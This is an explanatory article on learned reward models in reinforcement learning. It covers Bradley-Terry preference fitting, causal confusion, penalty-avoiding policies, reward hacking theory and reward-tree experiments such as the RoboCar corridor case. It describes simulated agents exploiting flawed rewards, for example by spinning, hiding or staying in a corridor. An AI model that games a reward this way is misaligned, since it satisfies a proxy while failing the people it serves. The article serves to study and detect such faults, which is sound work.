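# Detecting reward-induced misbehaviour in learned reward models

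## Learned reward models and the ways they can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a reward model is a function, learned from data, that assigns each situation or answer a numerical score as a proxy for what people want. Developers use reward models where nobody can write the goal as a formula, as with simulated robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, chatbots. A program trained on such a model learns to increase the score, without access to the preferences it represents. If the score doesn't match those preferences, the program can settle on unwanted behaviour that scores well.

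Researchers would like to catch such faults by inspecting the reward model before they train any program on it. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) argue that this is easier with a differentiable decision tree than with a neural network.

### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. In the video game Pong, for example, two paddles bat a ball across the screen, and the agent controls one of them. Many times a second, the agent receives the current state of the game, in this case the picture on the screen, and picks an action (up, down or stay). Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

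The agent receives a reward after each step. In Pong, the reward is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time. An episode is one game, played to 21 points, and the return is the sum of its rewards, so a 21–15 win has a return of 6. The learning algorithm starts from a policy that moves the paddle more or less at random and adjusts it over many games to increase the average return. Only the return guides these adjustments, so if two policies have the same return, the algorithm does not favour the one a spectator would call better play.

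Most useful tasks, unlike Pong, have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer would have to express either goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often leave out something that matters. But almost anyone can compare two attempts at cleaning a table and tell which left it cleaner.

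### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of an agent's behaviour. They asked for comparisons because people gave these much more consistently than absolute scores. The system shows a person pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and the person marks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The system then fits the reward model to these judgements, the agent trains on the new scores, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips. Hired raters took three to five seconds over a typical pair. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

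A formula has to connect the scores with the choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model scores every step of a clip, and the scores add up to a total for the clip. If the totals are A for the first clip and B for the second, then

P(the person prefers the first clip) = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

Suppose the first clip's total is 3 and the second's is 2. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, the model predicts that the person picks the first clip with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. Equal totals would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

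Training uses the formula to find scores that fit people's known choices. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if the person picked the second. Training adjusts the scores until the total loss over all comparisons is as low as it can make it. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless raters by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71%.

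Different step scores can give the same prediction under this formula. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 102 also give 73%, and if the clips are of equal length, a designer could add the same amount to every step without changing any prediction. A negative score in a learned model therefore does not necessarily mean that people disliked that situation, since they may only have liked others more. A clip's total also doesn't show how the score is spread across its steps. A total of 3 might come from one step worth 3 or three steps worth 1 each, and the person's mark does not record which part of the clip led to their choice. The model has to divide the credit using patterns in the data, some of which are accidental.

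The Bradley-Terry model is still the common choice for learning rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses it to learn rewards from recorded behaviour, and *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train reward models for language models.

### What a person sees on opening a reward model

Bradley-Terry works with any function that produces scores, but the choice of function determines what someone checking the reward model can inspect.

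A linear model multiplies each measurement of the situation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) wrote a reward of this form for a simulated jet that has to fall in with another aircraft: minus the distance between the two, minus 0.05 times the closing speed, minus 10 times the error in the jet's upward axis. A person can read the weights to see what raises the score and by how much. But such a model can express little. In another of their tasks, the jet should stay at a distance of 20 from its target. A single weight on distance can favour being nearer or farther away, but not being at 20, unless someone adds "difference from 20" as a measurement. According to results reviewed in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a linear reward trained to the optimum can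 also score option B above option A even when every person preferred A.

A decision tree sorts a situation through a series of yes-or-no tests. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) introduced reward trees, in which each test compares one measurement with a threshold and each path ends at a leaf with a fixed reward. A person can trace any score back to the few tests that produced it. Bewley and colleagues learned a 17-leaf tree for a pursuit task, and a reader could see from it that an altitude below 50 leads to a low reward. Such trees need meaningful measurements, though. The Atari players that Kalra and Brown studied take in four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and a threshold on one of those 28,224 values would mean very little. Kalra and Brown therefore used soft decision trees, in which each test sends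 the situation left or right with some probability. A soft tree can be trained like a neural network and can take images as input, but its usual output blends all the leaves, so no single path accounts for the score.

A neural network passes the measurements through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Given enough units, it can fit almost any pattern of preferences. The network that Bewley and colleagues compared with their trees had three layers of 256 units, with about 100,000 adjustable numbers in total, and was small by current standards. None of those numbers is labelled as relating to altitude or distance, so researchers have to probe the network from outside, for instance by changing the input and recording how the score changes. In a reward model for a language model, the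 network is a full language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of choosing words.

### How the reward and the behaviour go wrong

A reward is misspecified when it ranks some behaviours differently from the people it is meant to represent. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give a clear example in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural-network rewards for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position (positive in front, negative behind) decreased together. The reward model learned to rely on the signed difference, which scores a spoon behind the patient's head better than one in the mouth.

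A routine check can miss this problem. Developers leave some comparisons out of the training and count how many of them the finished model predicts correctly. The feeding model got 97.6% right, after training on more than 52,000 comparisons, but the robot that trained on it fed the patient in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot that trained on the true reward. In a second task, a jointed arm has to reach a target. The learned reward model predicted 96.6% of held-back comparisons correctly, but the arm that trained on it succeeded in 10% of attempts, against 83% with the true reward. It folded up and spun. The learned reward gave the spinning policy a return of 45.0 and the competent one 3.4, so the learning algorithm had worked correctly and the reward was at fault.

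Testing a reward model on held-back comparisons fails as a check because they come from the same sort of recordings as the training comparisons. An agent seeking a higher score moves into situations that the recordings rarely contain, and the model's accuracy on familiar clips does not predict its accuracy there. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from work on reward models for language models.

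The spinning arm is also a case of causal confusion, in which a model rewards something that merely accompanied good outcomes in the data. In the recordings, high joint speed coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, so the model gave speed a small bonus that the agent could collect without limit. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts an example from driving. A dashboard light comes on whenever a human driver brakes, and a reward model may learn to reward braking when the light is on, even though the light had nothing to do with why the driver braked.

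Agents can learn a similar mistake even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, can learn to run right instead of going for the coin. Because this fault is in the policy, inspecting the reward would not reveal it.

A penalty-avoiding policy avoids low rewards without doing the intended task. Christiano and colleagues saw one in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley over and over. Kalra and Brown found another in the shooting game Beam Rider, where agents moved to one end of the screen and never fired. The term describes the agent's behaviour but not its cause, because an agent can also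 get stuck in such a habit under a sound reward.

Kalra and Brown use the term silent misalignment for a fault in the reward model that does not show in the agent's behaviour under training conditions, by analogy with a bug that lets a program run normally. Their example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright without leaving a short track. They collected recordings of a cart that moved at random. The pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, so comparisons between the recordings carried almost no information about the track, and the learned reward depended mainly on the angle of the pole. Agents trained on this reward balanced the pole well, and because they usually started near the middle of the track, they seldom had reason to go near the edge.

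### When the fault comes to light

Inspection, which means examining the reward model before any agent trains on it, is the earliest chance to notice a fault. By then the developer has already collected the comparisons, which are needed with or without inspection. Bewley and Lecue estimate that about 600 comparisons take an hour of human time, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 take five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Inspection also takes the time of someone who knows the task well enough to recognise a wrong rule, and it may limit the choice of model if only some kinds are readable. Michaud and colleagues warn that their own inspection tools could create a false sense of security, because the tools can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to.

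The next chance to catch a faulty reward comes when an agent trains on it and somebody watches the agent. An Atari run took Christiano and colleagues about a day and cost $25 of computing at 2017 prices. One run is rarely enough, because results vary with the random starting point. Kalra and Brown trained ten agents on each version of each reward for their Atari tests, every one for ten million steps. The work of diagnosis is harder to estimate. When an agent plays badly, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the learning algorithm failed to find a good policy, as Michaud and colleagues point out. Tien and colleagues could tell which had happened with the spinning arm because they had the true reward and a competent agent to compare with, but a developer who resorts to a learned reward has neither.

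People can monitor the agent as part of training. In Christiano and colleagues' method, raters keep seeing clips of the agent's latest behaviour, and their ratings can correct the reward as it goes wrong. The endless Pong volleys appeared when the researchers removed this feedback. But raters can't correct faults that don't show in the clips.

A fault in a learned reward may not show until conditions change. When Kalra and Brown started the cart at the edge of its track, agents trained on the learned rewards failed to keep it on the track, whether the reward model was a tree or a neural network. That failure did no harm in a simulator, but a car that brakes in response to a dashboard light would fail on a road. Testers can try unusual conditions before release, but they have to think of them first, and a tester who thinks of moving the cart to the edge already has some suspicion that the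 reward ignores the track.

It is an open question whether the type of reward model changes how early a person finds the fault. Kalra and Brown report that they could see the CartPole and Beam Rider faults in their soft trees before training an agent, but with the neural networks they had to train agents first. How far we can rely on this result depends on whether anyone tried as hard to read the networks, whether the people reading the trees already knew what to look for, and how well agents perform when they train on a reward simple enough to read.

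## Why an agent can earn more by avoiding penalties than by doing the task

A policy that avoids penalties can be the best policy under a learned reward. This depends partly on the reward model's scores and partly on facts about the task that the model doesn't contain, such as what ends an episode and how long an episode can last. An invented shooting game, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how these factors combine.

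### A worked example

An episode of the game lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if enemy fire destroys the player's ship. An active player moves around and shoots. At each step it scores with probability 0.1 and loses its ship with probability 0.01, so it survives for about 100 steps and scores about 10 times. A passive player sits in a corner that enemy fire can't reach, so it survives all 1,000 steps but never scores.

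Suppose the learned reward model gives b for every step and an extra w for every score. The average returns are then

Active player: 100b + 10w

Passive player: 1,000b

The passive player earns more when 1,000b is greater than 100b + 10w, which simplifies to w < 90b. With w = 1 and b = 0.05, the passive player earns 50 and the active player earns 15, even though a score adds 20 times as much as surviving a step. With b = 0, the passive player earns 0 and the active player earns 10.

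This reward model contains no explicit penalty. But an agent that loses its ship at step 100 misses out on 0.05 reward for each of the remaining 900 steps, a total loss of 45 that the passive player avoids.

A negative b causes a different problem. The table below keeps w at 1 and adds a player that crashes its ship on the first step.

| Reward per step (b) | Active player | Passive player | Crashes at once |
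|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −10 | −200 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 50 | 0.05 |

At b = −0.2, an average step of active play earns 0.1 from scoring and loses 0.2, so the shortest episode gives the highest total reward. Active play is the best of the three only when b is between about −0.1 and 0.011.

### Why the comparisons do not settle the constant

Preference data often contain no information about b, because a constant cancels out when the clips are the same length. Kalra and Brown used clips of 25 states for their Atari games and 20 for CartPole. If one 25-step clip from the shooting game has three scores and another has one, the totals differ by 2w whatever b is, and with w = 1 the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a person picks the better clip 88% of the time. The reward models in all four rows of the table make this prediction. They fit the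 training comparisons and held-back comparisons of the same length equally well, so collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help determine b.

The value of b therefore comes from something other than the data, such as the starting values of the model's parameters or the range of scores the designer allows. Kalra and Brown limited the leaf rewards in their Atari trees to between 0 and 1, which rules out negative rewards. Setting the minimum reward at zero can turn a small penalty into a large bonus for survival. If the raters' choices fit a reward of −0.05 for the step on which the ship is lost, 0 for a quiet step and 1 for a score, the active player earns about 9.95 and the passive player 0. Adding 0.05 to every step makes the lowest reward zero and leaves the predictions for equal-length clips unchanged, but the active player now earns about 15 and the passive player 50.

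Comparing clips of different lengths would help determine b. If a person watches one whole episode of each kind and prefers the active one, the model can only fit that choice by making 100b + 10w greater than 1,000b. But whole episodes take longer to watch, so raters could judge fewer pairs in an hour than they can with short clips.

### When every episode has the same length

Passive play can also win in a game where b makes no difference. Suppose that a hit no longer ends the episode but costs p, and play continues for all 1,000 steps. The active player now scores about 100 times and takes about 10 hits:

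Active player: 1,000b + 100w − 10p

Passive player: 1,000b

Since both players collect the same 1,000b, hiding earns more than active play when p is greater than 10w. With w = 1, active play earns 50 less than hiding if p = 15 and 50 more if p = 5.

Here short clips do contain the relevant information, because some include hits and others include scores, and people's choices between them show how the two compare. If people mind a hit more than ten times as much as they value a score, hiding is the right policy. Otherwise the reward model has the ratio wrong. It might overrate the harm of a hit, or it might fail to recognise a successful shot, in which case w is close to 0 and even a slight penalty makes the agent hide. Someone inspecting the model has a fair chance of noticing this kind of fault, because the model contains both rewards.

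### When the reward is right but the agent never learns the task

An agent can end up hiding even when the reward is correct. In the fixed-length game with w = 1 and p = 5, skilled active play earns 50 more than hiding. But active play beats hiding only if the agent scores more than five times per hit. A beginner that scores with probability 0.01 per step and takes a hit with probability 0.05 averages 10 scores and 50 hits per episode, so it earns 240 less than it would by hiding. If practice raises its scoring probability to 0.05 and lowers its hit probability to 0.02, it still earns 50 less.

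A learning algorithm that follows the average return may therefore teach the agent to stop moving long before it reaches that level. After that, the agent rarely shoots, so it gets little practice or evidence that shooting could increase its return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not the best ones under the reward. They add that better optimisation can then change behaviour abruptly, and cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

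Inspecting the reward model would not reveal this problem, because the model isn't faulty. For the same reason, an agent hiding in a corner doesn't prove that its reward is misspecified.

### Does adding a constant change the best policy?

Two papers on reward trees seem to disagree about whether adding a constant to every reward matters. Kalra and Brown, who use rewards from 0 to 1, say a designer can choose other limits because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change policies. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) say that adding a constant leaves the fit to the preferences unchanged, but they choose the sign of their rewards carefully because it can affect what the agent learns to do.

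Bewley and colleagues estimate a return for each recorded flight of their simulated jet, then shift the estimates so that either the lowest or the highest is zero. A leaf's reward is a weighted average of these returns, each divided by the length of its flight, so all the leaves' rewards have the same sign. In a landing task, the episode ends when the jet passes the landing point, or after 25 steps if it doesn't. Ending early generally means success, so they used negative rewards so that every extra step lowers the total. Their other two tasks always last 20 steps, and for these they used positive rewards. They call this choice arbitrary, but found trees with positive rewards somewhat easier to read.

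Kalra and Brown's remark is right when every episode has the same length, because a shift then adds the same amount to every policy's return. It is also right for a task that never ends, if the algorithm gives later rewards less weight so that the totals stay finite. Every episode in their CartPole task lasted 200 steps, whether or not the pole had fallen. They removed the usual signal that ends the episode because it reveals information about the true reward. In ordinary CartPole, a reward model that gives 1 to every state could teach an agent to balance the pole, since the agent would stop collecting reward when the pole fell.

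The remark doesn't hold when the agent's behaviour affects the length of the episode, as in games where the player can run out of lives. A positive constant in the reward then encourages the agent to stay alive, which may have contributed to the hiding that Kalra and Brown saw in Beam Rider. A reward that undervalues successful shots can also produce hiding, so the constant may not have been the cause.

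Bewley and colleagues' rule works for landing because an early end is usually a good sign, but in the shooting game an early end is a failure. Negative rewards there could teach the agent to crash and positive ones could teach it to hide, so a designer would have to limit the size of b as well as choose its sign.

Researchers have met the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that the usual reward formulas have a hidden bias that suits some environments and harms performance in others. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*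 (2020) describes two forms of this bias. Rewards that are always positive encourage the agent to survive, while rewards that are always negative encourage it to end the episode.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that the standard method implicitly gives zero reward after an episode ends, which is one source of the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues instead treat the end as a state in which the agent remains, and learn a reward for that state too. In the shooting game, if a destroyed ship went on earning b for the rest of the 1,000 steps, the active player would earn 1,000b + 10w and the passive player 1,000b, so b would no longer affect which player earned more. Allowing rewards of either sign, as *Addressing reward bias* recommends, removes the built-in bias towards survival or termination, but it wouldn't determine the value of b in a model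 trained on equal-length clips.

Which strategy earns more also depends on the weight given to later rewards. Most learning algorithms multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value. In the shooting game with w = 1 and b = 0.05, this discounting reduces the passive player's return from 50 to 5.0 and the active player's from 15 to 7.5, so active play now earns more under the same reward model. Passive play earns more only when w is below about 9.9b, compared with 90b without discounting.

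### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some changes to a reward never alter the best policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified an important family of them in 1999, now known as potential-based shaping. Designers use it to give an agent hints that help it find a distant reward, which is one way to help the beginner in the shooting game. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from one state to the next:

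new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose states where the ship is lined up with an enemy have a potential of 2 and all other states have a potential of 0. Ignoring the discount, the agent gains 2 when it lines up and loses 2 when it moves away, so it can't gain by repeating this. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for one from the first state and one from the last. The first state's term is the same for every policy that starts there, so if the final state has a potential of 0, the new reward ranks those policies in the same order as the old one.

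The condition on the final state is easy to break. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the original result covers endless tasks and tasks with an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts each bonus on the following step, so a bonus for the last state would stay in the return and could change the best policy. Time limits cause the same problem. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that they can stop an episode in a state with any potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the designer must impose the condition when an algorithm learns the potential from data, because training does not guarantee it.

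The same formula shows why the constant b is a problem. If the shooting game has no time limit and γ = 0.99, we can give every state a potential of −5 except the destroyed ship, which must have 0. An ordinary step then gains 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05, the same as the bonus in the example. The step on which the ship is lost gains 5, which equals the discounted value of a bonus of 0.05 on that step and every later one. The bonus of 0.05 per step is harmless if losing the ship also brings this reward of 5, but comparisons of equal-length clips do not lead a reward model to include it.

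### What preference data can determine in principle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which rewards would remain possible if a developer had unlimited data. They assumed a finite number of states and actions, and people who make mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If people compare clips of every possible length, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete episodes, the data cannot rule out potential shaping (with the same potential in every starting state) or determine the reward of steps that the agent can never reach. Neither ambiguity changes the best policy in that environment.

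This agrees with the arithmetic of the shooting game. In this framework, a finished episode continues forever with zero reward. A constant bonus is therefore not potential shaping when episodes can end early, and comparisons of complete episodes would expose it. But Skalse and colleagues leave limits on clip length to future work. Their reassuring result for clips relies on comparing clips of different lengths, even a single step with an empty clip, so it doesn't apply when all of a developer's clips have the same length.

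Raters' mistakes help show how far apart two clips' totals are, because raters err more often when the totals are close. If raters always picked the clip with the higher total, their choices would show only the order of the clips. In some environments, that isn't enough to determine the best policy, however many clips people compare. Real raters don't follow the formula exactly, which Skalse and colleagues list among the limits of their work.

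A developer may learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. Expert demonstrations can leave the reward almost completely undetermined wherever the same action has different results in the new environment. Comparisons of clips narrow it down further, but they don't constrain the reward for steps that are possible only in the new environment.

### Hackable rewards

Even a reward with no free constant is unlikely to agree with people's wishes about every policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a true reward and a proxy, such as a learned reward model, hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If the pair of rewards is unhackable, raising the return under the proxy can never lower the true return.

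In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse cleaning job above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores small differences in value can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

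For the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum of the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps discounted. Policies can therefore be treated as points in a space, where each reward function has a direction in which the return rises fastest. If these directions differ for two rewards, switching between some pair of nearby policies raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly the best under the proxy are considered. With a finite list of policies, though, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

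A small bonus in the shooting game shows how strict this standard is. Suppose people care only about scores, worth 1 each, and the learned reward adds b = 0.005 per step. Active play earns 10.5 and hiding earns 5, so the agent won't hide. But a cautious player that survives all 1,000 steps and scores nine times earns 14, which beats the active player's ten scores. The two rewards are therefore hackable, even though people lose only one score in ten.

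Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to bad behaviour in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release.

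*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a hackable proxy in a way that accounts for how much harm is done. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. It is hackable if the best policy under it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If the base policy in the shooting game is an ordinary player who scores six times, a proxy is hackable if its best policy is to hide, but not if its best policy is the cautious player.

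### What someone reading a reward model needs to know

A reward tree's values of 0.05 for a quiet step and 1.05 for a score aren't enough to predict whether an agent will hide. The agent will hide if the episode can run for 1,000 steps and the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards. If the limit is 200 steps, hiding earns 10 and active play about 13, so the same reward is harmless. It is also harmless when the episode has a fixed length and hits lose the agent little reward.

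Precise reading may not be enough either, because behaviour can change suddenly when two policies are nearly tied. At b = 0.011, active play earns 11.1 and hiding earns 11.0. At b = 0.0112, active play earns 11.12 and hiding earns 11.2. Changing the reward per step by 0.0002 barely affects the best return, but the best policy goes from ten scores to none. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that this holds more generally. The best achievable return changes smoothly with the reward, by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any single reward, but the best policy can jump. Xu also shows that entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices, removes the jumps but lowers the return somewhat. These results concern ideal policies, and a real learning algorithm may not find the best one on either side of a tie.

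A developer who knows the rules of the game can check for this kind of fault by comparing the total reward for a passive episode with the total for a competent one. The check also works when the reward model is a neural network that the developer can't read, because the network can score recordings of both episodes. The developer needs a recording of competent play, or a good estimate of how often a competent player scores and how long it survives.

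An agent's performance can depend heavily on conditions outside the reward model, such as where the cart starts in CartPole. Agents trained on the hard output of Kalra and Brown's tree (the reward of the single most probable leaf) earned the full 200 points under the true reward when the cart started near the middle of its track. When it started at the edge, they averaged 7.7 points, while agents trained on the true reward averaged 172.

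## Experiments with reward trees built from threshold rules

Tom Bewley and his co-authors ran the main experiments with reward trees whose rules each compare one measurement with a threshold. Bewley and Lecue tested the method in 2021 on four simulated tasks, partly with preferences from 62 people. Bewley and colleagues revised the method in 2022 and compared it with neural networks in a flight simulator. Both teams found faults by reading their trees, but they already knew each task's true reward, and in the clearest case they had already watched an agent fail.

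### How the algorithm builds a tree

The algorithm starts from recordings of whole episodes and people's judgements of which recording in a pair is better. Searching every combination of rules and rewards for the best tree would take far too long, so the algorithm works in four stages and looks for a good solution at each.

The first stage estimates a return for each recording from the comparisons alone. Bewley and Lecue asked people to rate each pair from 0 to 10, and converted the rating into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that one recording is better. Louis Thurstone's 1927 preference model, an older relative of Bradley-Terry, turns each probability into a difference in return. For example, a 90% preference corresponds to a difference of 1.28. The algorithm then picks the returns that match these differences most closely. Bewley and Lecue had tried Bradley-Terry first, but a single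 mistaken comparison often reordered the whole ranking. Bewley and colleagues returned to Bradley-Terry in 2022 with a different fitting procedure, and found that the choice of model mattered little.

Next, the algorithm turns the returns of whole recordings into rewards for single steps. It divides each recording's return equally among its steps. A leaf's reward is the average of these values over all the steps that fall in the leaf:

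leaf reward = sum over recordings of (return ÷ length × steps in the leaf) ÷ total steps in the leaf

Equal division is crude, because a viewer may have judged an episode by its last second or by what seemed about to happen next. Bewley and Lecue chose it because the alternatives were less robust or too slow. Fitting the leaf rewards by least squares, for instance, gave extreme rewards to leaves that only unusually good or bad recordings had visited, even if the visit lasted a single step.

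The third stage grows the tree from a single leaf, one rule at a time. The algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every measurement at every candidate threshold from the recordings, and keeps the best split. The 2021 version picks the split that groups together steps with the most similar values, while the 2022 version picks the split that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. Both versions stop at 100 leaves, if not earlier.

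A tree that large would be hard to read and would fit noise in the data, so the last stage prunes it. The algorithm removes rules one by one until a single leaf remains, and scores the tree at every size by adding a small penalty per leaf to its prediction error. The tree with the lowest score becomes the reward model. Bewley and Lecue used a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and found that the final structure was sometimes quite sensitive to this number, so a slightly different penalty could have given them different rules.

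### A two-leaf example

Suppose A, B and C are 10-step recordings of a car driving to a goal. People prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with 90% confidence. The best-fitting returns are evenly spaced, and since their scale is arbitrary, let them be 10, 0 and −10. The table also shows how long the car spends near the goal and how long in a corridor along the middle of the field.

| Recording | Return | Value of each step | Steps near the goal | Steps in the corridor |
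|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | −10 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the tree splits on distance, 14 steps fall in the near leaf, which has a reward of (8 × 1 + 5 × 0 − 1 × 1) / 14 = 0.5. The other 16 steps fall in the far leaf, which has a reward of (2 × 1 + 5 × 0 − 9 × 1) / 16, or about −0.44. The returns of A, B and C are then about 3.1, 0.3 and −3.4, so the tree predicts all three preferences correctly.

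If the tree splits on the corridor instead, each leaf has 15 steps, and the rewards are 0.67 inside it and −0.67 outside. The returns are 6.7, 0 and −6.7, which also predict all three preferences.

The 2022 rule for choosing splits can't separate these trees, because neither makes a mistake. The 2021 rule selects the split on the corridor, because it minimises the sum of squared differences between each step's value and the reward of its leaf. This sum is 20 before any split, 13.4 after the split on distance and 6.7 after the split on the corridor. The corridor split reduces the sum more because the car in recording A was inside the corridor throughout but took two steps to get near the goal. When every step gets equal credit, a condition that holds throughout a good episode can look more important than the outcome that made the episode good.

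### Four tasks and 62 raters

Bewley and Lecue used these tasks:

- Pendulum: swing a pendulum upright and hold it there.
- LunarLander: bring a craft down gently on a landing pad.
- FoodLava: steer a dot through a small maze, out of a "lava" region and into a "food" region.
- RoboCar: drive a four-wheeled car around four obstacles to a goal, which appears in a different place each time.

Each task has a hand-written reward, which the researchers treated as the true reward when judging the results. They trained a pilot agent on this reward and recorded its episodes, from its first clumsy attempts to its most competent ones.

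The 62 participants in an online survey each rated 10 pairs of recordings per task, which gave 620 comparisons per task. They watched the recordings in each pair side by side as looping videos, with no time limit. The researchers grew one tree per task from the answers and trained five agents on each tree. In a parallel experiment, a program supplied 600 comparisons per task by looking up the true reward.

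With these simulated preferences, the agents did as well as the pilot on Pendulum and RoboCar and slightly worse on LunarLander and FoodLava. With the survey preferences, agents did nearly as well on Pendulum and LunarLander, but the method failed on FoodLava and RoboCar, which participants had also ranked as the harder tasks to judge.

### The car that stayed in its corridor

In RoboCar, the car starts at the centre of the field, facing right, and an episode lasts 200 steps. Agents trained on the survey tree sometimes reached the goal. In other episodes they did not move towards it and seemed to optimise only for staying level with their starting point on the overhead map.

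Bewley and Lecue then read the tree, which has eight leaves:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | 0.613 |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | 0.047 |
| Farther away, above the corridor | −0.565 |
| Farther away, below the corridor | −0.458 |
| Farther away, in the corridor, goal mostly behind on one side | 0.254 |
| Farther away, in the corridor, goal mostly behind on the other side | 0.149 |
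| Farther away, in the corridor, goal roughly 39° to 123° off to one side | −0.41 |
| Farther away, in the corridor, any other direction | −0.050 |

The corridor runs from 1.64 below the starting point to 1.68 above it. The first two leaves make sense, since they reward closeness to the goal. But a car far from the goal loses about half a point for every step outside the corridor, and inside the corridor it earns a positive reward only when it faces away from the goal. The tree penalises leaving the corridor on either side, and the agent learned to avoid those penalties, so Bewley and Lecue must have made a slip when they wrote at one point that the agent developed a bias towards leaving it.

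The researchers attribute the tree's reward for staying in the corridor to causal confusion. The goal could appear anywhere, but the car always started facing right, so goals on the right were easier to reach. In most of the successful recordings, the pilot drove straight ahead and rarely left the corridor, so staying in it was associated with success.

Bewley and Lecue attribute the reward for facing away from the goal to the obstacles. In many successful recordings, the car first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle. In many failures, it drove straight at the goal and got stuck. A step on which the car was far from the goal and facing it was therefore more likely to come from a failure. A rule against touching obstacles would have captured the real problem. Bewley and Lecue aren't sure why the algorithm didn't use the contact measurement it had, but suggest that participants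 may have penalised collisions inconsistently. They could not explain the rule at 39° and attributed it to chance.

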